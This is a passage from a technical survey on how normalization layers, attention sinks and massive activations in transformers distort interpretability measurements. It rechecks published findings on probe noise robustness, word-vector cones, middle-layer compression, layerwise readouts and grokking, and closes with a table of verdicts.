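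### First-token norms and attention sinks

Removing LayerNorm also keeps the first token's vector from growing much longer than the others. In the original GPT-2 Medium, its length jumps to about 3,600 at layer 3 and drops again near the end, while in the altered model it stays similar to that of the other tokens throughout.

The added loss favours this result because it penalizes differences between the first position and the rest. But Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without that loss. The constant divisor is probably enough to cause the change, because a very long vector now reaches the next block at full length.

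If sinks depended on the first token's large norm, they should have disappeared too. Instead, the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% (confidence interval 53.1% to 58.1%) to 45.3% (42.0% to 48.5%). The intervals don't overlap, so the drop was real, but most of the sinks remained.

Baroni and colleagues infer that the model has other ways to direct attention to the first token. An obvious candidate is the learned vector that GPT-2 adds to the embedding at each position. The first token always gets the same vector, which a head's keys and queries can use to recognize it without any massive activation.

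There are three reasons for caution. The 55.3% comes from the original model, not the copy that was fine-tuned normally, so fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the drop. The threshold also hides weakened sinks, because a head whose attention to the first token falls from 95% to 35% still counts as a sink. And the heads learned their sinks while LayerNorm was in place, so 500 steps of fine-tuning may not have been enough to remove them.

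The experiment therefore shows that sinks can survive without a large norm, but not that they can form without one. Evidence that they can form comes from the models that Sun and colleagues trained from scratch. Their DynamicTanh model developed more sinks than the standard one, with much smaller activations. Together, the two results make a good case that most heads don't need a large norm to form or keep a sink, though it helps some of them.

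### What carries over to the original model

In their LessWrong post, Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm doesn't play a large role in language modelling. The conference paper, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, makes the narrower claim that these models can perform comparably without it at inference. The evidence supports the narrower claim better, because each model was fine-tuned for hundreds of steps, during which it could learn a substitute for whatever LayerNorm had been doing. The small final drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the original model made little use of LayerNorm.

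A similar loss doesn't guarantee similar internals either. The confidence neurons stop working in the altered models, so anyone using one of these models to study how GPT-2 adjusts its confidence would miss a real mechanism. But gradient-based patching maps for the indirect-object task looked very similar in the original GPT-2 Small and both fine-tuned copies, which is some evidence that the task's information passes through the same layers and positions. The maps cover the whole residual stream, so they can't show whether the same attention heads are involved.

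An analyst can learn more by testing a claim on all three versions of the model:

| Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Holds | The effect doesn't depend on a changing scale |
| Holds | Holds | Fails | The effect depends on normalization, or removal disturbed it |
| Holds | Fails | Fails | Fine-tuning alone changed it |
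| Fails | Fails | Holds | The altered model is compensating for the missing layers |

The second row is ambiguous, but freezing the scales in the original model can help resolve the ambiguity. If an effect also disappears in that test, which leaves the weights unchanged, normalization is the likely cause.

Freezing the normalization scales is usually the easier test, because it needs no retraining and uses the original model. A model fine-tuned with a constant divisor is more useful for large interventions, such as zeroing a massive activation. With frozen scales, that intervention gives later layers an unnaturally short vector. The fine-tuned model has at least learned to work without rescaling.

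Exact attributions in the altered model also can't be used to correct attributions in the original. If a head's attribution is 0.3 in one model and 0.2 in the other, the difference doesn't measure the error from freezing the scale, because fine-tuning may have changed what the head writes.

### Small models trained without normalization

Training a small model without normalization from the start avoids the transition. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers this way on tasks such as adding 7 to a three-digit number. They compared ordinary MLP layers with mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to one of several smaller MLPs. When they zeroed the MLP output, accuracy was 11.9% for the ordinary model and 44.3% for the mixture-of-experts model, whose attention layer had taken over more of the computation.

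This result is easier to interpret because the model has no normalization. Only the unembedding comes after the MLP, so zeroing the MLP's output removes exactly its attribution from each logit, and no change of scale can be mistaken for repair by the attention layer.

Their finding also points to a problem with this approach, because if replacing the MLP changes what attention learns, removing normalization could too. *ReLU's Revival* gives a direct example from language models trained without LayerNorm. In these models, ReLU improved perplexity by 8.2% over GELU, the activation function developers usually prefer. A circuit found in such a model may therefore never be learned by a normal one.

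The gate that Kanavalau and colleagues use is a compromise, because training starts with RMSNorm and the gate phases it out. They tested it on models with 1 to 30 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Removing all the normalization raised the loss by 0.8% to 1.8%, excluding one run that went badly wrong. Keeping only the final RMSNorm was more reliable and raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. But that version still rescales the logits, so direct logit attribution remains approximate and confidence neurons could still work.

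### DynamicTanh and other elementwise functions

"Normalization-free" doesn't always mean linear. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduced DynamicTanh as a replacement for every normalization layer, including the final one:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

where $\alpha$ is a single learned number. The function treats each coordinate separately and, as *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) notes, is close to linear for small values.

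The earlier two-coordinate examples show what this changes. The table gives the first coordinate of the output, with a gain of 1, no bias and $\alpha = 0.2$:

| Input | RMSNorm | Constant divisor of 5 | DynamicTanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.89 |
| (4, 4) and (3, −3) separately, then added | 2 | 1.4 | 1.20 |
| (14, 2) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.99 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| (1, 7) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

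In the last two rows, adding (0, 6) to the stream no longer changes the first coordinate, so a component can't weaken another's contribution by writing to a different coordinate. But the second row shows that the parts still don't add up to the whole, so an analyst needs an approximation to split a logit among components. The approximation will be worst where the coordinates are large.

Elementwise functions make some calculations easier. *SCALAR* (2025), which studies how features in one layer affect features in the next, uses DynamicTanh in its toy language models for this reason. Its method requires the Jacobian of each MLP block, the matrix of rates at which every output changes with every input. The Jacobian of an elementwise function has nonzero entries only on the diagonal, whereas LayerNorm makes every output depend on every input.

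Newer work aims more to improve performance than to make models easier to analyze. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026), for example, searches for elementwise functions that outperform normalization. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* tried DynamicTanh in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model and recommends combining it with a method that rescales the weights. The combination reduced massive activations while preserving performance on other tasks.

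### Models larger than GPT-2 XL

Both removal procedures have been applied only to models up to GPT-2 XL. Baroni and colleagues adapted their code to the Pythia models but ran out of time to finish. Their 2026 conference slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list removal in Pythia and beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question. Kanavalau and colleagues say their experiments don't cover the extreme activations of modern language models.

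Removing normalization took 1.5 GPU-hours for GPT-2 Small and 26 for GPT-2 XL, so compute isn't yet the main obstacle. The amount of fine-tuning data also grew more slowly than model size, although Baroni and colleagues consider four models too few to establish a trend.

Massive activations are likely to be a bigger problem. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector is a little under ten times as long as the others. In Llama 2 7B, one of the first token's 4,096 coordinates is about 2,600, which alone gives that token a scale of at least 40. Ordinary tokens probably have a scale well below 1, since the median magnitude is 0.2. The ratio could easily be 100 or more, so a shared constant would fit the first token far worse than it does in GPT-2. Fine-tuning would first have to shrink an activation that the rest of the model depends on, as the ablations showed.

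## Rechecking published findings

A paper's methods section often contains enough detail to tell whether normalization or sink tokens could have produced its main result. Five questions cover most cases:

1. Which measurement carries the claim? A paper may report dozens of numbers while its conclusion depends on one of them. A change in the running model's accuracy is safer ground than a cosine, a share of variance or a noise threshold.
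2. How did the researchers treat the normalization scale? They may have frozen it, recomputed it, or left the normalization layer out.
3. Did the sample include sink tokens? If the researchers averaged activations over whole sentences, it did.
4. Does the claim compare layers, checkpoints or models whose activations differ in size?
5. Which rerun would settle the matter? A good one changes only the suspected cause.

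For the second and fourth questions, it helps to imagine multiplying all the activations by 10. Lengths, projections and noise thresholds would grow tenfold, so comparing them between layers is risky. Cosines and participation ratios wouldn't change, but they can still mislead because one huge coordinate can dominate both.

Rechecking a finding can be as simple as rerunning the analysis without the first token, or with each layer's activations divided by their typical size. Baroni and colleagues have published GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, so rechecking a claim about GPT-2 without normalization requires no training. A null result is weak evidence unless the rerun also detects an effect known to exist.

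### Robustness to noise across layers

Researchers often test whether a model represents a property by training a linear classifier, called a probe, on its activations. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) pointed out that a probe's accuracy stops being informative early in training. One probe for OLMo 2 1B separated morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Its accuracy reached about 94% by step 4,000 and barely changed over the next 32,000 steps.

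The paper therefore added random noise to the activations and recorded the lowest noise level at which accuracy fell below 60%. It tried levels of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and gave a layer a score of 10 if it withstood them all. A high score, or critical noise, means a robust layer:

| Training step | Probe accuracy | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
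| 10,000 | 94.3% | 7.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 95.0% | 2.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 36,000 | 95.4% | 1.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

The abstract presents this as a robustness gradient that develops across the layers while accuracy stays flat.

The trouble is that the noise has the same absolute size in every layer, while the activations don't. Suppose every test sentence lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary at distance $D$. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate also has standard deviation $\sigma$ along the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so

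$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma^* = \frac{D}{\Phi^{-1}(0.6)} \approx 3.9\,D$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma^*$ the critical noise. An early layer with $D = 0.5$ has a critical noise of about 2. If a late layer arranges the sentences in exactly the same way but with activations five times as large, its critical noise is about 10. The late layer looks five times as robust, although the only difference is size.

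Reblitz-Richardson later reran the test with noise proportional to the root mean square of the activations, and Reblitz-Richardson reports the outcome in the paper on calibrating interpretability instruments:

| Measurement | Raw noise | Noise relative to activation size |
|---|---|---|
| Critical noise of late layers divided by that of early layers | 7 to 15 | about 1.8 to 2 |
| Critical noise after accuracy levels off | falls from 18.3 to 4.7 | roughly flat, from 13.8 to 15.0 |

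The layer ordering also did not hold at 8 of the 37 checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson withdrew the claim that robustness declines after accuracy levels off, and no longer presents the remaining factor of about 2 as a real difference between layers.

The calibration paper describes the original finding as late layers being more fragile, but they had the higher critical noise, which means they were less fragile. Its raw figures also don't match the original table, where the ratio at the last step is 10.0/1.8, or 5.6. The later analysis must have used a wider range of noise levels, because a critical noise of 18.3 isn't possible with levels that stop at 10.

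The remaining factor of 2 is hard to interpret because the root mean square measures only the overall size of a vector. In the earlier example of a stream with one coordinate at 1,000 and the other 4,095 at 1, the root mean square is 15.7. Noise a tenth of that size would be larger than the ordinary coordinates, so a probe that relies on them would fail and the layer would look fragile. The original study also averaged activations over each whole sentence, so any outlier at the first token entered every average.

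The error was discovered after publication, in a fresh review of the project's ledger of claims done without the context of the earlier working sessions. The result had been reread many times in those sessions, but the error went unnoticed. It was not found through a calibration test, and Reblitz-Richardson says it isn't established that the written protocol would have caught it in advance.

The original paper described the right test but noted that it had not yet been run. Its limitations section says that raw noise thresholds may partly reflect activation size, and that the finding would be weaker if it disappeared under normalized noise. The paper justifies the raw units by saying that every comparison stays within one layer at one checkpoint, but a gradient across layers compares different layers. Asking the fourth question in the list above would have been enough to flag the claim.

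The paper's accuracy results are less sensitive to activation size. Probes passed 70% accuracy at step 1,000 for single moral words, step 2,000 for sentiment, step 5,000 for moral meaning that depends on context, and step 6,000 for grammar. A linear probe can compensate for larger activations with smaller weights, so activation size is unlikely to explain that order.

A comparison between fine-tuned models is harder to judge. Three copies of OLMo 2 1B, trained further on moral stories, moral statements and general text, had nearly the same probe accuracy (74% to 75%) but average critical noise of 7.38, 5.63 and 6.94. Reblitz-Richardson considers comparisons of raw noise valid within a single layer. That's reasonable if the three kinds of training left the activations equally large, which the paper didn't check.

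The original study also found the gradient in OLMo 3 7B, with a critical noise of about 10 in late layers and 2 in early ones. This adds little support, because that measurement also used raw noise and would have the same distortion.

### The narrow cone of word vectors

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words. The average would be close to 0 if the vectors pointed in all directions equally, but in GPT-2's last layer it was about 0.99. The vectors are usually described as crowding into a narrow cone, which makes it sound as though the model hardly distinguishes one word from another.

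The average cosine turns out to be a statement about a single vector. Scale every word vector to length 1 and let $m$ be their mean. Then, counting all pairs,

$$\text{average cosine} = \lVert m\rVert^2 = \sum_i m_i^2$$

so each coordinate makes its own separate contribution. Suppose vectors have 768 coordinates, one of which is always 30 while the others vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average cosine is about $900/(900+767)$, or 0.54, and all of it comes from the constant coordinate. Raising that coordinate to 276 would bring the average to 0.99. Without it the average would be 0, and the other 767 coordinates would distinguish the words just as well as before.

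Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates often dominate the cosine, so real models resemble this example. The high averages are correct, but they come mostly from a few coordinates.

Sink tokens probably don't cause the cone. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a sink counts no more than any other token. If one of 100 tokens is a sink, it appears in 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2%, and can't shift the average by more than 0.04. The coordinates that create the cone must therefore be large at many tokens, which makes them outlier features rather than massive activations. Finding a cone after dropping the first token doesn't rule out outlier features as the cause.

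Standardizing the coordinates is useful for comparing words, but it is a poor test of this claim. It subtracts the mean, and vectors with zero mean have an average dot product of zero, so the cone would vanish regardless of the data. Deleting only the dominant coordinates is a fairer test, because a cone could survive it.

The distortion also affects results that seem to correct for the cone. Ethayarajh measured the cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different contexts, then subtracted the average cosine similarity between random words as a baseline. When the baseline is 0.99, the difference can't exceed 0.01, so it barely distinguishes words whose vectors change with context from words whose vectors don't. Tests of concept directions have the same problem when outliers distort their random baselines.

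The finding that the vectors share a strong common direction holds up, and it matters to anyone who ranks words by raw cosine similarity. The broader reading that contextual vectors are nearly interchangeable doesn't follow from the measurement.

### Compression in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, reported that the middle layers of language models compress information, and that features from these layers often work better for other tasks than features from the last layer. One of their measures was matrix-based entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of a text's total squared activation length along the $i$-th principal direction, then

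$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A low $H$ means that a few directions account for nearly everything. In many models, $H$ drops in the middle layers and rises again towards the end.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced this drop to the massive activation at the first token.

A small calculation shows how little the entropy then depends on the other tokens. Take 99 ordinary tokens of equal length, and add a sink 100 times as long that points in a direction of its own:

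| Arrangement of the 99 ordinary tokens | Entropy without the sink | Entropy with the sink |
|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular to one another | 4.60 | 0.10 |
| Split evenly between two directions | 0.69 | 0.06 |

In the second row, the ordinary tokens really are compressed, from 99 directions to two. The entropy falls by 3.9 without the sink but by only 0.04 with it, and an analyst comparing layers would easily overlook such a small change next to the drop that the sink causes.

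The massive activation explains the drop in entropy, which is real and occurs when the activation appears. This undermines the inference that the model is discarding information about ordinary tokens, because the same drop would occur if it discarded nothing. The experiment on Llama 3 8B supports this reading, since removing the massive activation eliminated most of the drop, so compression of the other tokens could explain little of it. The experiment isn't conclusive, because removing the MLP output that creates the activation may also have changed how later layers processed those tokens.

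A better rerun would keep the model unchanged and scale every token's vector to the same length before computing $H$. This reduces the sink's share of the total to 1/100 and brings the vectors closer to what the next block in a pre-norm model receives. If the entropy still dropped, the ordinary tokens would be the likely cause.

Researchers test the claim that middle layers provide better features by measuring how well those features work on other tasks, which doesn't involve the entropy. But explaining the advantage with the entropy drop needs new evidence.

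It would also be wrong to treat massive activations as nothing more than a nuisance for measurement. Fahradyan and colleagues argue that they simplify the network in a different sense. A neuron with a threshold behaves differently on each side of it, and a very large coordinate can push the input so far from the thresholds that small changes no longer cross them. The researchers counted how many thresholds cut through a small neighbourhood of each input, and how many predictions stayed the same under small changes designed to alter them:

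| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | Accuracy | Unchanged predictions | Thresholds nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| Four largest activations set to zero | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| Four random activations set to zero | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |

The random activations are much smaller, so this control has the same weakness as the one with median-sized values. Zeroing also damages the model so badly that its predictions may be unstable for other reasons. Still, the results are consistent with a real simplification around each input, which is different from losing information about the text. The word "compression" tends to obscure this difference.

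### Readability in T5 and GPT-2

Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, study models that generate text by gradually turning noise into vectors in the representation space of T5, a Google language model. A decoder then converts these vectors into tokens. When Du and Ma decoded the vectors of successive layers, the deeper layers seemed to lose information about the tokens. They rechecked this apparent loss on 128 further texts while varying the normalization.

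For T5, they measured the share of tokens that the decoder recovered:

| T5 activations | No normalization | One scale for all tokens | Separate scale for each token | T5's final normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 5 | 78.8% | 64.9% | 99.97% | 100% |
| After block 6, before the final normalization | 61.8% | 27.0% | 99.91% | 100% |

The vectors contained the information, but the decoder needs normalized input and failed when their lengths varied widely. Dividing all the vectors by one shared number didn't help because it keeps those differences, and here it made recovery worse. Dividing each token's vector by its own root mean square removed nearly all the errors, so the learned gain contributed almost nothing.

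The long vectors mostly belonged to ordinary tokens, not to padding or the end-of-text marker, so leaving out special tokens would not have fixed the curves. Du and Ma don't know why those ordinary tokens had such long vectors.

In GPT-2, the same check changed the shape of the curve:

| GPT-2 activations | Without the final LayerNorm | With the final LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 11.6% | 7.2% |
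| Layer 10 | 22.5% | 25.9% |
| Layer 11 | 21.0% | 32.3% |
| Block 12, before the final LayerNorm | 12.5% | 38.6% |

With LayerNorm, recovery rises steadily. Without it, recovery falls from block 10 to block 12 and then jumps to 38.6% at the model's output. The last block neither scrambles the answer nor suddenly produces it, although the curve without LayerNorm could suggest either.

The cause differs from that in T5. GPT-2's unembedding is a plain matrix, so dividing a token's vector by a positive number can't change which logit is highest. Consistent with this, applying a shared scale left recovery at exactly 22.5% in layer 10 and 12.5% in block 12. The improvement must depend on the other parts of LayerNorm (the mean subtraction, learned gain and bias). The division can matter only by changing the size of the rest of the vector relative to the bias.

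The model learned the final LayerNorm's gain and bias for vectors at the end of the network, and they may not suit earlier ones, which could explain the decline at layer 5. Du and Ma therefore don't recommend normalizing every intermediate layer. Analysts who do apply the final normalization, as the logit lens does, should attribute low readings in early layers partly to the lens.

### Compression after late generalization

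Some networks fit their training examples quickly but begin to answer new ones correctly only much later, a pattern called grokking. Researchers study what changes inside the network at that point, and one common measure is the effective rank of the embedding matrix. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, audits this measure. If the matrix has singular values $s_i$, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

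Multiplying the matrix by 10 doesn't change any $q_i$, so this measure passes the scale test. Normalization could affect the result only by changing what the network learns.

Truong trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. In the MLP networks, the effective rank at the moment of generalization was typically three to five times its eventual value. Measuring the rank only at that moment can also hide a qualitative difference between networks. Two networks trained with slightly different limits on the size of their weights had ranks of about 46 and 48 when they generalized. After long training, the first network's rank was still 42, while the second's had fallen to 12.

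The rank settled roughly 18,000 steps after generalization. Truong presents this as a correction to Yunis and colleagues (2024), who reported that networks find low-rank solutions at the same time as they generalize. The audit identifies no published study whose conclusion is reversed.

To find out what controls the delay, Truong compared an MLP, a transformer without normalization, and the same transformer with LayerNorm added. The comparison uses the fraction of the total compression that is complete when the network generalizes:

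$$f = \frac{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{gen}}}{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{end}}}$$

If the rank starts at 50 and ends at 10, a rank of 15 at generalization gives an $f$ of 0.875, and a rank of 40 gives 0.25. The measured $f$ was 0.66 for the MLP, 0.87 for the plain transformer and 0.25 for the transformer with LayerNorm. Adding LayerNorm moved most of the compression from before generalization to after it.

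Truong tested and rejected the natural explanation that LayerNorm makes the network insensitive to the size of its inputs and so lets it answer correctly before its embedding has become simple. The test normalized only the embedding's output, by its root mean square. Truong predicted beforehand that, if the explanation were right, $f$ would fall below 0.40 and the rank would fall as the weights grew after generalization, with a rank correlation below −0.30. The correlation was −0.56, as predicted, but $f$ was 0.90, about the same as without normalization. Truong rejected the explanation because both predictions had to hold, though it would have passed if the correlation had been the only test.

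This control is also limited because it normalizes the vectors only once, at the start, whereas LayerNorm acts inside the network as well. Insensitivity to vector size at each block could still cause the delay. A closer comparison would use RMSNorm everywhere the other transformer has LayerNorm.

The evidence for the LayerNorm effect comes from a few random seeds and at most 60,000 training steps. We think it is good evidence that normalization can change the timing in this small transformer. It doesn't support Truong's stronger claim that normalization causes the MLP's long delay, since Truong describes no normalization layer in the MLP. In a separate set of longer runs, a transformer without normalization also took about 27,000 steps to finish compressing after it generalized.

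Truong's audit also corrected one of its own results. On the addition task, the rank correlation between the limit on weight size and the time of compression was 0.95 with five limits but only 0.29 with nine.

### The missing field-wide audit

These cases don't show how common such problems are. Researchers rechecked these findings because they had reason to doubt them, and several were checking their own work. Reblitz-Richardson makes the same point about the calibration paper, which includes only failures that someone noticed. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to choose a sample of papers in advance and apply the same reruns to each. No field-wide audit of normalization effects seems to exist.

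The closest work to a recheck of published findings is an audit of causal claims. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined whether ten interpretability papers stated the assumptions that their causal conclusions require. None had a section on those assumptions or a test that could have shown the claim to be false, although three included a partial sensitivity analysis. In five, the researchers treated a score, such as the size of an ablation effect, as causal evidence without explaining why it qualified.

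Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts aren't estimates for the field. Two people then coded 30 papers, and Lin and Liu report that none of these had a dedicated section either. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't establish whether the full papers had one.

For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the chosen components account for all the causal routes, patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the output measure reflects the property of interest. They do not list an unchanged normalization scale, although a patch that changes the scale also changes what every other component contributes. This assumption would be easy to add, and authors could test it by reporting each main effect with both a live and a frozen scale.

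### Verdicts

In this table, "reinterpreted" means that the measurement stands but supports a different conclusion:

| Finding | Check | Verdict | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to noise declines after probe accuracy levels off | Noise relative to activation size | Withdrawn | The results based on accuracy |
| Late layers are many times more robust than early ones | Noise relative to activation size | Reduced | A factor of about 2 with no clear cause |
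| Contextual word vectors crowd into a narrow cone | Splitting the cosine by coordinate | Reinterpreted | A strong shared direction, mostly from a few coordinates |
| Middle layers compress information | Separating the sink from other tokens | Reinterpreted | A real drop in entropy, and better features for some tasks |
| Deep layers of T5 and GPT-2 lose readable information | Applying the final normalization | Reinterpreted | Low readings caused by the readout |
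| LayerNorm delays compression in networks that generalize late | Adding only LayerNorm | Upheld, with few seeds | An effect in one small transformer |
| Insensitivity to input size explains that delay | Normalizing only the embedding's output | Withdrawn | Other effects of LayerNorm as possible causes |
| BERT's separator tokens contribute a lot because they receive much attention | Multiplying weights by value lengths | Reinterpreted | Attention that mostly does nothing |
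| Backup heads take over from ablated name movers in GPT-2 Small | Freezing every normalization scale | Upheld | About 80% of the backups' growth in effect |
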